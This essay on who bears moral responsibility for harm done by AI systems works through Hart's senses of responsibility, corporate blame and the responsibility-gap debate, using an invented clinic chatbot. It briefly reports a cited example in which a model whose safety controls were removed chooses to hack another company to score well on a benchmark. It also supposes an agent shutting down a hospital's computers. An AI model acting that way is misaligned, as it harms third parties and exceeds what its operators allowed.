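# Who is morally responsible for AI safety, and what the public can verify

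## What does it mean to be responsible for harm done by an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm. Much of that work falls to developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They choose what a model learns from, how to test it and when to release it. Philosophers, lawyers and the companies themselves disagree about whether developers are also morally responsible for what their models do. Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a company has met its responsibilities because the company usually holds most of the evidence.

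An AI system can cause harm in ordinary use, when a person asks a sensible question and gets a dangerous answer, or through misuse, when someone uses it to commit fraud or attack a computer network. It can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it, before any customer has used it. This is a particular worry with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent tested with a live internet connection can affect people who never agreed to take part in the test.

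An invented case of ordinary use can help separate the ideas involved in responsibility. A developer trains a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce answers in everyday language. A clinic pays to use the model in a chatbot on its website. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, asks the chatbot what she can take for a sore back. It recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. A week later she is in hospital.

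### Five senses of the word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*, to show that "Who is responsible?" can mean several things. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers, meaning he had a duty to protect them, and he was also responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems. With small changes, the scheme gives five senses of responsibility that fit the clinic.

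Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. A party has it if it helped to bring about the outcome, whether or not it did anything wrong. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In this case, the model produced the recommendation, the clinic had made the chatbot available to patients, and the patient was on warfarin and took the ibuprofen. If any one of these conditions were missing, the rest would not suffice, so the developer, the clinic and the patient were all causes. People easily forget that the test does not determine who is to blame. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They reply that an investigation cannot explain how someone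 was hurt without identifying causes.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent a certain kind of harm before it happens. Before the patient opened the chat window, the developer ought to have found out how its model handles medical questions, and the clinic ought to have checked that the tool was fit for its patients. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that AI developers must think even harder about side effects than other designers do, because they often cannot predict what their systems will decide. Porter and colleagues require that such a duty be clear, suited to the context, feasible, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. For example, one nurse could not feasibly read every chatbot conversation as it happened, so a clinic that gave her this task could not fairly blame her for missing one.

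Liability is a legal duty to pay, stop or repair. In negligence, the main basis for injury claims in English and American law, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach harmed her. Other forms of liability don't require the party who pays to be at fault. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that this vicarious responsibility doesn't require the responsible party to have helped cause the harm.

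The law can also hold one party liable and leave the conduct of others unexamined. When an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver received a criminal sentence for endangerment. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they worry that focusing on the person closest to the accident can hide earlier omissions, such as a poor safety culture or missing safeguards in the vehicle.

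Answerability means owing an explanation or justification to those harmed. In *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, Buddeberg includes in responsibility an obligation to justify one's own behaviour with good reasons. The patient may want to know why the clinic trusted a chatbot with questions about medicines, and what the developer knew about its mistakes. A good answer may clear the party that gives it, and some philosophers hold that a party can owe one even if it did nothing wrong. But an explanation may not be enough. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Da Silva (2024) doubts that explaining an outcome can make up for the lack of a culprit when the victim's complaint is that she has had no redress.

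### When is blame deserved?

The fifth sense, blameworthiness, is the most demanding. To be blameworthy is to deserve blame for an act or outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require that the agent had enough control over what she did and knew enough about what she was doing and its possible consequences. Lacey's *Responsibility without consciousness* (2015) traces a version of these two conditions through Hart back to Aristotle. Porter and colleagues add that the agent must have fallen short of a moral duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect.

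The knowledge condition is harder to define. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him. But if he works at the gym, threw away the instruction booklet unread and ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him, at least not completely.

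A clinic manager who never opened the developer's documentation is in much the same position as John. The developer's staff could not have foreseen this patient and this painkiller, but they could have foreseen that a model which answers medical questions would sooner or later give somebody a harmful answer. Some philosophers say that a general belief that someone might come to harm is enough for blame, while others require a belief about the kind of event that occurred. Most versions of the condition depend on what the agent could reasonably have foreseen, not on what she actually thought of.

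If developers were responsible only for risks they actually knew about, they could avoid blame by running fewer tests. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants judged a developer that had skipped its evaluations much as they judged one that had run them and ignored the results for profit. This suggests that the public would consider "we never checked" a weak defence. However, the scenarios also differed in how much agency the AI had, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of skipping evaluations, and a survey of intuitions cannot settle who deserves blame.

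Control is a separate problem, because nobody at the developer or the clinic chose the chatbot's words. Lauwaert and Oimann compare the users of autonomous systems with a driver who knows that she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer at the moment of the collision, but she chose to drive knowing the risk, and they think that this is enough to make her responsible. They conclude that blame does not require control over events once they are under way. One could also say that she had control when she decided to drive, and that the equivalent decisions for the chatbot were to release it and to put it on the clinic's website. Both arguments require that someone could have foreseen the risk. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm calls for someone to be responsible but no one meets the conditions.

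Hardly anyone in the literature thinks a chatbot itself can be to blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) gives the usual reasons, among them that AI systems have no consciousness and no concept of punishment. Ordinary people are more open to the idea. Some of the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) assigned a share of the legal fault to an AI system, although one set that share at only 20 per cent, reasoning that it was the deployer's job to teach the system what not to reveal. Porter and colleagues warn that people and institutions can use talk of blaming machines to shift their own responsibility onto something that cannot bear any.

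### The chain of actors

Different parties make the many decisions between the training of a model and the harm to a patient. The developer trains the model and decides how to test and release it. The deployer, here the clinic, uses the model in a product or service. The user types the question. In this case she is also the person who gets hurt, but a nurse might instead consult the chatbot about someone else. Investors fund the training and can press for an early release. Regulators decide what tests the law requires, if any, and whether to enforce them. Two of these parties are companies or public bodies with hundreds of members, and philosophers dispute whether such an organisation is a group agent, with judgements of its own, or only the sum of its members.

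Each party can bear a different kind of responsibility for the same bleeding. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model overlooks drug interactions, the developer warned the clinic in plain terms, and the clinic's manager filed the warning without reading it. The developer still helped cause the bleeding, and it owes the patient an explanation of why it supplied a clinic with a model that had that weakness. But most of the blame belongs to the clinic, and a court may well order it to pay. The patient also helped cause the bleeding by taking the tablets, but did nothing wrong. A regulator that could have demanded tests of medical chatbots but never did failed in a forward-looking duty, even though it had no direct involvement with the product. The investors' responsibility depends on what they knew and what they pushed for.

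If the developer instead knew about the weakness and left it out of the documentation, the clinic has at least a partial excuse, because it had no warning to read, and the blame moves back to the developer. The patient might still be able to sue the clinic. The two cases look the same to her. Only the developer's test records and what it sent to the clinic would show which one happened, and she has seen neither.

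### Answering to somebody

Visibility is a moral matter, and not only a convenience for researchers, because an explanation is owed to someone. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, a 2023 statement that the revised text of *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, therefore treats responsibility as a relation. It holds that it is better to ask to whom a party is responsible than only to call the party responsible. The person to whom a company is responsible needs information to know what to ask, and some power to respond so that the company can't ignore her.

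The most useful account of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The definition can also apply to private companies. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, and companies have no voters or ministers above them, but the definition doesn't require the actor to hold public office, and courts and inspectors deal with companies every day.

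Bovens's definition of accountability is stricter than everyday usage. Openness alone does not meet it, because publishing a report does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. The obligation to give an account can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but an actor that remains free to give whatever account it likes is not accountable in this sense. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be legal; a resignation or ruinous publicity is enough. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an organisation accountable. A developer could have the virtue and publish a great deal in good faith without being answerable to any forum.

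If the developer in the clinic's case announces that its model answers 98 per cent of medical questions safely, that announcement is disclosure, a company's own statement about its systems or conduct. Verification is a check by someone who does not depend on the company's word. A university hospital with no stake in the product could verify the claim by putting its own questions to the model and getting a similar figure. The hospital's result, whatever it is, does not oblige the developer to do anything. Accountability requires something like a health regulator that can summon the developer, ask what happened in the other 2 per cent of cases, and order the chatbot off the clinic's website if the explanation is poor.

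The public is a weak forum for accountability. Bovens doubted that the citizen panels and interest groups to which agencies report were yet full accountability mechanisms, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions. The same is true of the millions of people who use a chatbot. Some of what an inspector needs to see should not be made public. A description of how to get round a model's safeguards would be dangerous on a public website, and test records may contain patients' data or trade secrets. Inspectors therefore have to do part of the checking in confidence, on the public's behalf. The patient then has to rely on the inspector instead of the company, and she has good reason to do so only if she can find out what the inspector was allowed to examine, who paid for the work, and what happened when the inspector found a problem.

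## Can a company be morally responsible, or only the people in it?

The developer in the clinic's case is a company, and philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve blame. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) calls the two positions individualism and collectivism. Individualists think only human beings can be morally responsible, so no blame remains once everyone who contributed to a harm has taken the blame they deserve. Collectivists think that some organisations can be responsible in their own right, and that in extreme cases an organisation can be to blame when none of its members is.

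In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operator, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards throughout the company. Yet, as List recounts, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, because lawyers first had to find an individual who was liable. An AI developer could fail in the same way, with everyone involved having a partial excuse. One team rushes its tests, another assumes that somebody else has checked for drug interactions, and an executive trusts a summary that leaves out the bad news.

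### Companies as agents

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that a company can act for reasons of its own. He pointed to its internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart showing who has authority over what and rules for which decisions count as the company's. When a manager signs a contract in line with those rules, the company has signed it. French concluded that companies are full moral persons, with the usual rights and duties of moral persons.

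In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Philip Pettit imagines a six-inch robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen bottles upright. It has a purpose, registers its surroundings, and reliably acts on both, which is all he requires of an agent. Companies do the same with products and markets. Some critics reply that a company is only a web of contracts, and that its "intentions" are a figure of speech, as when someone says the market "thinks" bank shares are too expensive. Pettit says this doesn't follow, because trees and animals both consist of cells, yet only animals are agents. Unlike a market, a company has a decision structure that settles how it will respond to new evidence.

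A robot that knocks a bottle off a table may be an agent, but nobody would blame it. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy, 2023) quotes three further conditions from List and Pettit that an agent must meet to be fit for blame. It must face a choice between good and bad or right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. The last two are close to the knowledge and control conditions for blaming a person. Piovarchy applies all three to Volkswagen, which broke emissions laws on a large scale. The company's choice harmed other people, it understood the harm and the law, and it could have complied.

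A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a choice that could hurt people. Pettit argues that the developer can also judge the options, because a group forms a judgement when its members put a proposition to it and decide on it by the group's rules. Members who can make moral judgements as individuals can propose them to the group.

Control is harder to establish, because a company acts only through people. If an engineer releases a model and controls her own actions, it's not obvious what the company controls. Pettit answers with the analogy of a flask of boiling water. One molecule hits the glass hard enough to crack it, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company assigns someone to release the model and has someone else ready to step in if she doesn't. The company controls whether the model is released and the engineer controls whether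 she is the one who releases it, so both can be responsible, though for different things.

Companies can also commit themselves in words, which robots and animals can't. Pettit distinguishes reporting an intention from avowing it. A person who only reports an intention can say later that she misread her own mind. If she avows the intention, she gives up that excuse, and if she promises, she also gives up the excuse that she has changed her mind. Authorised spokespersons make such commitments for a company. When its officers sign a loan agreement within their powers, unhappy shareholders can't get out of it by claiming that the officers misreported what the company intended. By the same reasoning, if a developer's chief executive promises to test every model before release, the developer has made that promise.

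### A release that most of the committee opposed

An individualist may grant all this and still say that a company's "judgement" is shorthand for what most of its members think. List and Pettit reply with a puzzle about voting. In a version for an AI developer, a committee of three decides on releases. It votes separately on whether the safety tests are valid and whether the risk is below the company's threshold, and it releases the model if and only if both findings pass.

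| | Are the tests valid? | Is the risk below the threshold? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B trusts the tests and thinks they show too much risk. C thinks the tests are flawed but believes on other grounds that the risk is low. The findings that the tests are reliable and that the risk is low each pass by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although B and C both oppose releasing it.

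The committee's decision therefore differs from what most of its members think. It could instead follow the majority on all three questions, but then it would hold that the tests are valid, that the risk is low, that these two findings are enough for release, and that the model should not be released. A company that has to act, and to give outsiders reasons for its actions, can't work with such inconsistent views. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, roughly, a procedure that treats members equally and settles each question only by their votes on that question cannot guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements for every combination of individual views. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore be prepared to overrule its majority on some question.

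Suppose the committee must also make a third finding, that the model's safeguards work, and B and C think they do but A does not. Each finding still gets two votes, so the company releases a model that nobody on the committee wanted to release. List describes three judges in the same position. By majority vote, they find that the defendant did the act, that the contract prohibited it and that the contract was valid. The court therefore rules against him, although each judge privately thinks he is not liable. If people were responsible only for decisions they had voted for, none of the judges would be responsible for the verdict.

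B and C are not blameless in this example, because they knew the rule and could count the votes, and either could have pointed out that most of the committee opposed the release. Pettit's own version depends on the members not noticing such opposition. The workers in a firm they own vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable. The chair announces the result without asking who wants to give up the money, so nobody learns that everyone was against doing so. Three people deciding together whether to release an AI model would find it hard to claim the same ignorance.

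Whoever decided that the committee should vote on findings also bears some responsibility, especially if they saw that the rule could produce this result. A direct vote on release would have stopped the model. The puzzle doesn't arise in a company whose chief executive makes the decision alone, because the company's judgement is then his. At most, the example shows that a group can have a view of its own. Whether the group deserves blame for acting on that view depends on the three conditions.

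### The case against blaming companies

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist at Santa Clara University, has argued since 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. In his original argument, responsibility for an intentional act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body they directly control. Employees can do this, but a company has no mind or body of its own, so the responsibility is theirs. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, adds that collectivists misunderstand "as-if" intentions, which people ascribe to a thing because it behaves as if it had them, as when a gardener says that a plant wants water. On this view, the release committee's decision is a tally that three people produced and other people acted on.

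The boiling flask is a fair reply to the point about bodies, since one can control an outcome by ensuring that someone, no matter who, brings it about. The point about minds is harder to answer. List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and that this is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think they are real. Someone who believes that real intentions require consciousness will not accept this, and List doubts that companies are conscious. The two sides disagree about what a mind is, and more facts about how companies work seem unlikely to settle it.

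In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) mainly argue against the idea that a robot could be responsible because a company can be, but many of their objections concern companies in general. They grant for the sake of argument that a company can have beliefs and intentions, but deny that this is enough to make it blameworthy for a particular harm.

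They begin with Pettit's worry that when a company does harm, every employee may have an excuse, leaving a shortfall in responsibility. They reply that a bad outcome does not guarantee that anyone is responsible for it. List agrees, and gives the example of a freak stampede in a town centre, where no one is to blame because the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. He also says that we cannot infer that companies are responsible just because gaps in responsibility are undesirable. A collectivist therefore cannot infer from nearly two hundred deaths that the ferry company was guilty. She has to show separately that the company faced a choice, had access to the relevant information and could have acted differently. The inquiry's findings about Townsend Thoresen go some way towards showing this.

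Pettit also fears that if nobody could blame companies, people would set them up so that no individual was ever fully at fault. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who does this is responsible for doing it. That seems right about founders who plan it, but it helps less when a company drifts into such an arrangement unintentionally, over many years and reorganisations.

Their objection about control is that a company can do only what its members make it do. It therefore resembles a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered, and it would nearly always have an excuse. But a company also influences its members. Its procedures determine which test results reach the committee and which employees get bonuses for a launch, and they were often in place before the current staff arrived. List compares members to the parts of a body. A person's visual cortex contributes to what she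 does, but the action is hers, and he thinks it would still be hers if a separate agent did the work of one of those parts.

Bhargava and Velasquez also object that theories of corporate blame leave no room for excuses. Suppose a foreign official planted a mole in the oil company BP, and the mole caused a spill. BP would not be to blame, but a theory that blames the company whenever its employees are innocent cannot explain why. The three conditions do seem to explain it if BP had no reasonable way of finding out about the mole, because none of the company's decisions determined whether the spill happened.

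They also ask for an account of how the company's intention brings about the harm. In their example, a mafia boss plans to murder a rival, but the boss's toddler mistakes a loaded gun for a toy and shoots the man first. The boss wanted the rival dead but did not murder him. With an AI model the connection will often be clearer, since staff release the model because the committee decided to. An outsider would need the committee's minutes to prove that connection.

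Fining a company also costs cleaners, customers and small shareholders who had no part in the decision, while the people who made it may never be punished. Bhargava and Velasquez cite the legal scholar John Hasnas, who accepts that punishing companies makes managers prevent wrongdoing by their staff, but objects that it is collective punishment and unjust even when it works.

Pettit replies that whether a company deserves blame is a separate question from how to penalize it. List mentions restrictions on a company's operations as an alternative to fines. Employees could still lose their jobs if a company were ordered to withdraw a model, so choosing the penalty carefully reduces the unfairness without removing it. But prison also harms the innocent children of guilty parents, and we still blame the parents. List and Pettit would blame the company in addition to the people who acted for it.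 When nobody examines the company's role, blame may fall only on the person nearest the accident, as it did on the safety driver in the Uber case.

Velasquez also has a political worry, that people who see a company as a whole person and its members as only parts may think it right to sacrifice the members to the company. French encourages this view by calling companies full moral persons. List avoids the problem by separating duties from rights. Because he thinks companies have no experiences, he concludes that they don't matter for their own sake and have rights, such as owning property and signing contracts, only so far as those rights serve people. On this view, an AI developer could deserve blame without having any claim to sympathy.

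Some companies may be unable to consider the harm they do. Piovarchy imagines ACME Co., whose constitution rules out giving up profit to protect the environment. It poisons a village's water and bribes officials to get away with it. If blame requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, ACME has an excuse, which is hard to believe. ACME's conduct expresses the judgement that harm to the villagers is no reason to stop. Piovarchy proposes that a company can be blameworthy for such a judgement even if it could not have judged otherwise, though he admits that not everyone will share this intuition. An AI developer would be in ACME's position if its release procedure covered revenue and competitors but not injuries.

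List suggests that a powerful organisation in a high-stakes setting should get its charter or licence only if it first shows that its procedures make it fit to be held responsible. By this standard, Townsend Thoresen should never have run a ferry service if it could not have shown this.

The collectivists are more convincing about developers that have working procedures for weighing harm and stopping a release, because those developers meet the three conditions about as well as a person does. The objections about penalties are serious, but they concern what should follow from blame. Even an individualist can accept that a developer has legal duties, and that someone must give the patient an explanation on its behalf. The two sides still disagree about whether she can justifiably resent the developer itself, as well as the people who work there.

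### Executives, directors and investors

Individuals still have to answer for their own part, whether or not a company can itself be morally responsible. List distinguishes between people who carry out a company's decisions (such as managers), people who authorise them (such as directors and shareholders) and people who designed the organisation (such as its founders). Any of them can bear responsibility if they played their part knowingly and voluntarily. Salviato, whose doctoral thesis denies that companies have moral responsibility of their own, similarly divides individuals' responsibility into direct involvement in wrongdoing and responsibility for the company's structure. There may be no formula for sharing out the blame. Garrett (1989) discusses the claim, which he traces to French and Patricia Werhane, that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be redistributed to individuals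 even in principle.

Executives usually have the weakest excuses. They see more of the evidence than anyone else and can stop a release, and they often chose both the committee's rule and its members. An executive who could have overturned the committee's vote cannot use it as an excuse. Florida has sued Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, personally, so a court may have to consider whether he is personally liable.

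Directors rarely work on a model themselves, but they can replace the chief executive or demand to see the test results. A director who never asks for the results can't plead ignorance of them, just as the clinic manager couldn't plead ignorance of the developer's warning after leaving it unread. Founders may have left years earlier. Pettit compares them to parents, who bear some responsibility for the habits they instil but don't take over responsibility for what their grown children do.

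Pettit explains that a shareholder can sell her shares but cannot take her money back out of the company, and that limited liability protects her own property if the company goes bankrupt. Neither fact settles what she is morally responsible for. A saver whose pension fund holds a few shares in a developer knows nothing about its tests and can't influence them. An investor with a board seat who presses for a launch before the tests are finished has helped make that decision. Selling his shares afterwards would end his involvement, but the company would keep the capital and somebody else would own the shares. He could do more by voting against the launch or refusing to invest more until the tests are complete.

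### Researchers, objectors and safety teams

On Pettit's account, an engineer who releases a model is responsible for carrying out the release even if, as is often true, someone else would have done it had she refused. Her being replaceable shows only that the company had made sure of the release. List argues similarly that when a decision passes by a wide margin, no single voter could have changed the result, so if responsibility required making a difference, nobody on a unanimous committee would be responsible. He suggests using the causal test from the clinic's case instead, under which a vote can be a cause without being decisive. Being a cause is still not enough for blame. A researcher who improved the model's grammar contributed to the chatbot's answer, but she had no reason to expect that her work would put a patient in hospital. It would be different if she had seen the poor results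 on drug interactions and kept quiet.

Pettit counts people who could have blocked or challenged a decision, but did not, among those who carry it out, so employees who stay silent can share responsibility for it. This gives employees a duty to object, though its strength must depend on what they know and what they would risk by objecting. A member of the release committee can object by raising a hand, while a junior contractor may risk her job and, if her visa depends on it, her right to stay in the country. Employees who object can still be responsible for some of what follows. If B votes against the finding on risk and then writes the launch announcement, B has helped with the release. Employees who object can also become a source of information for outsiders, which raises separate questions of loyalty and confidentiality.

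Resigning ends a person's contribution but does not undo earlier work, and it can make the next decision worse. If B resigned and the company appointed someone who agrees with A, the same model would now go out with most of the committee in favour. B therefore has a reason to stay while there is still some chance of changing a decision. That reason weakens if B loses every vote and the company keeps citing B's presence as proof that it takes safety seriously, because B's reputation is then helping to sell releases that B opposes. Researchers at the same company could reasonably disagree about when they have reached that point.

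A developer with no safety team can say that it did not know about a danger, but that is a poor excuse if it chose not to look. A developer with a good team does know, so if it ignores a warning, it fully meets the knowledge condition for moral responsibility, and having the team makes its fault worse. If it gives the team enough time and follows its advice, but the model it releases still hurts somebody, the team's work is strong evidence that it took reasonable care.

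In the voting example, suppose B leads the safety team. B tells the committee that the risk is too high, but two colleagues outvote B. The company can still truthfully tell the public that its head of safety took part in the decision. To judge whether B's presence counts for or against the company, the public would need to know how B voted and how often the company has held back a model at the safety team's request.

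## Is anyone responsible for harm that no one could predict?

Suppose that all three members of the release committee voted to release the clinic's model, and that the evidence supported their decision. The developer had tested the model on thousands of medical questions, many of them about painkillers and blood thinners, and it had answered them safely. Nobody rushed a test or ignored a warning. The model still recommends ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin because of something in how she worded her question, and she ends up in hospital. Some philosophers think that no one is to blame for harm of this kind.

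The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People have traditionally held the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this no longer works for machines that learn, because their makers cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Put as a list of premises, it runs as follows:

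1. The people who make and use a learning system neither control nor foresee what it does in a particular case.
2. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control over it and either foresaw it or should have foreseen it.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, when a system's learned behaviour causes harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

The argument concerns blameworthiness, although Matthias drew the same conclusion about legal liability. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that the developer may still have helped cause the harm and had duties before the release. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, and living with the gap. Sparrow's argument points towards giving up the weapons. Neither meant to give companies an excuse. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies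 like Google and Apple.

### What can a developer foresee?

The premise about prediction is true of particular acts. A programmer who writes every rule herself can usually work out why her program did something. Summarizing Matthias's argument in *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) explains that in machine learning the computer does much of the programming, so people often lose control well before anyone uses the system. Often the only way to find out how such a system will behave in a situation is to test it there, and real users produce situations that no tester thought of.

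Even when no one can predict a specific harm, the kind of harm may be foreseeable. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know which civilian it might kill, or when, but Lauwaert and Oimann say that she knows, or should know, that weapons like it can kill civilians. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a recent reply to the gap argument, similarly argues that the exact time and size of a complex system's failure may be unpredictable, but the failure still comes from human intentions interacting with the environment in which the system was trained. In its example, an operator disables the safety controls on a GPT model and tells it only to score well on a security benchmark, and the model selects hacking another company as the fastest way to do so. The operator could not have named the victim, but anyone who gives a capable system a goal and removes the limits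 on how it pursues that goal can expect it to try something harmful. Foreseeability can also be a legal question, as in California's claim that an attack was foreseeable.

Whether a developer could have foreseen a harm depends largely on how broadly the kind of harm is described. Every developer can foresee that its model will hurt somebody somehow, so the knowledge condition would excuse nobody if that were enough. But nearly every developer would be excused if the description had to include the patient's exact wording. A sensible middle course is to require a description specific enough for a careful developer to work out what to test or which safeguard to add. "Dangerous advice about combining medicines" is specific enough, so the developer in the clinic's case could foresee the kind of harm the patient suffered. It could still have been blameless, because it had tested for exactly that.

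### Releasing a system known to be unpredictable

Besides the driver with epilepsy, Lauwaert and Oimann describe an officer who arms a child soldier. The child then kills civilians. Few people would blame the child, but most would blame the officer, who armed the child knowing that he would not be able to control what happened next. Lauwaert and Oimann ask why the same should not hold for someone who deploys an autonomous weapon.

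Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call this indirect blame in *Artificial agents*. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is indirectly to blame for the crash because he could have stayed out of the car. Someone who sabotages another person's car may also be indirectly to blame for a crash, even though they weren't driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish a system's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous car has no operator, but if it crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame.

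So the decision to release a model can itself be blameworthy, but it isn't always. The child soldier example makes the argument look easier than it is, because arming a child is wrong even if nobody dies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a sober driver who has an accident without being negligent, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes. She knew that driving sometimes kills people, but she isn't to blame, because the risk she took was acceptable. Similarly, releasing a model isn't wrong just because the developer knows it is unpredictable. Whether it is wrong depends on how likely and serious the harm is, who benefits, whether the people who could be harmed have agreed to the risk, and whether the developer skipped a precaution it could reasonably have taken.

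Unpredictability is a poor excuse when the stakes are high. If the developer could estimate the risk to patients, it foresaw the kind of harm and has to defend its decision to accept that risk. If it had no idea how large the risk was, it exposed patients to that risk and can't claim to have judged it acceptable. The same ignorance would matter much less in a model whose mistakes do little harm, such as one that suggests names for pets.

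### Could the machine take the blame?

Goetze compares blaming a computer to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Thomas Hellström has suggested that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which uses a score to reward or penalise what a system does, might be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that penalising a model this way is like retraining a dangerous dog, which may change the dog's behaviour but doesn't treat it as a member of the moral community.

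Lauwaert and Oimann think blaming something is pointless unless the blame can affect it, and that blame can't affect today's AI systems. They are less sure about future systems. They imagine a scientist replacing a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do exactly the same job, and ask whether it would still be absurd to say that a machine could feel pain. Even a machine that felt pain might not be blameworthy, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

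For AI agents with no identifiable owner, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways for the state and third parties to hold the agent itself, or some entity associated with it, accountable. The state could restrict what an agent does without believing that the agent deserved it, so the proposal doesn't challenge the premise about blame. It also has little bearing on the clinic, where everyone knows which company made the model. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that injury law currently puts AI systems in the same category as dogs, as objects that can cause harm but can't bear responsibility for it.

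### The case for a gap that remains

Defenders of the responsibility gap can agree that many developers are careless and deserve blame for it. Their strongest example is a developer that tested well and had good reasons to release its model, but whose model then caused a kind of harm that no one could have anticipated. Lauwaert and Oimann, who otherwise reject the gap argument, concede that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

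Defenders can add that, unlike a lightning strike, such harm comes from a system that people built, often for profit, and that selected a course of action in pursuit of a goal they gave it. Sparrow observed that a human soldier who did what an autonomous weapon might do would immediately face a war crimes charge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents, where the user, the developer and the deployer each lack complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

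The gap may also be a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Matthias says that the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a soldier who orders a drone to fire at a man it has misidentified as a terror suspect because of a manufacturing fault. They think most people would hold the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had found and shot the man himself. Christian List similarly warns that the combined responsibility of all the humans involved may be less than what we would assign to a person who had done the same thing.

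Suppose an engineer makes a small mistake in a test, and months later an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers as a result. She deserves some blame for the mistake, but far less than someone who shut the computers down on purpose. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require a case in which everyone is innocent.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that machines shouldn't be compared with adult humans. A system that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and when a young child breaks something, we don't usually feel that blame is missing. They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is self-contradictory. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it to someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible,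 so it must be possible to assign the blame, which means there is no gap. Either someone is to blame, perhaps indirectly, or the harm was an accident.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to that definition. The patient can say that her injury calls for someone to be responsible and that, unfortunately, nobody is. She can regret this without having a reason to do anything impossible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that there are other useful ways to define a gap.

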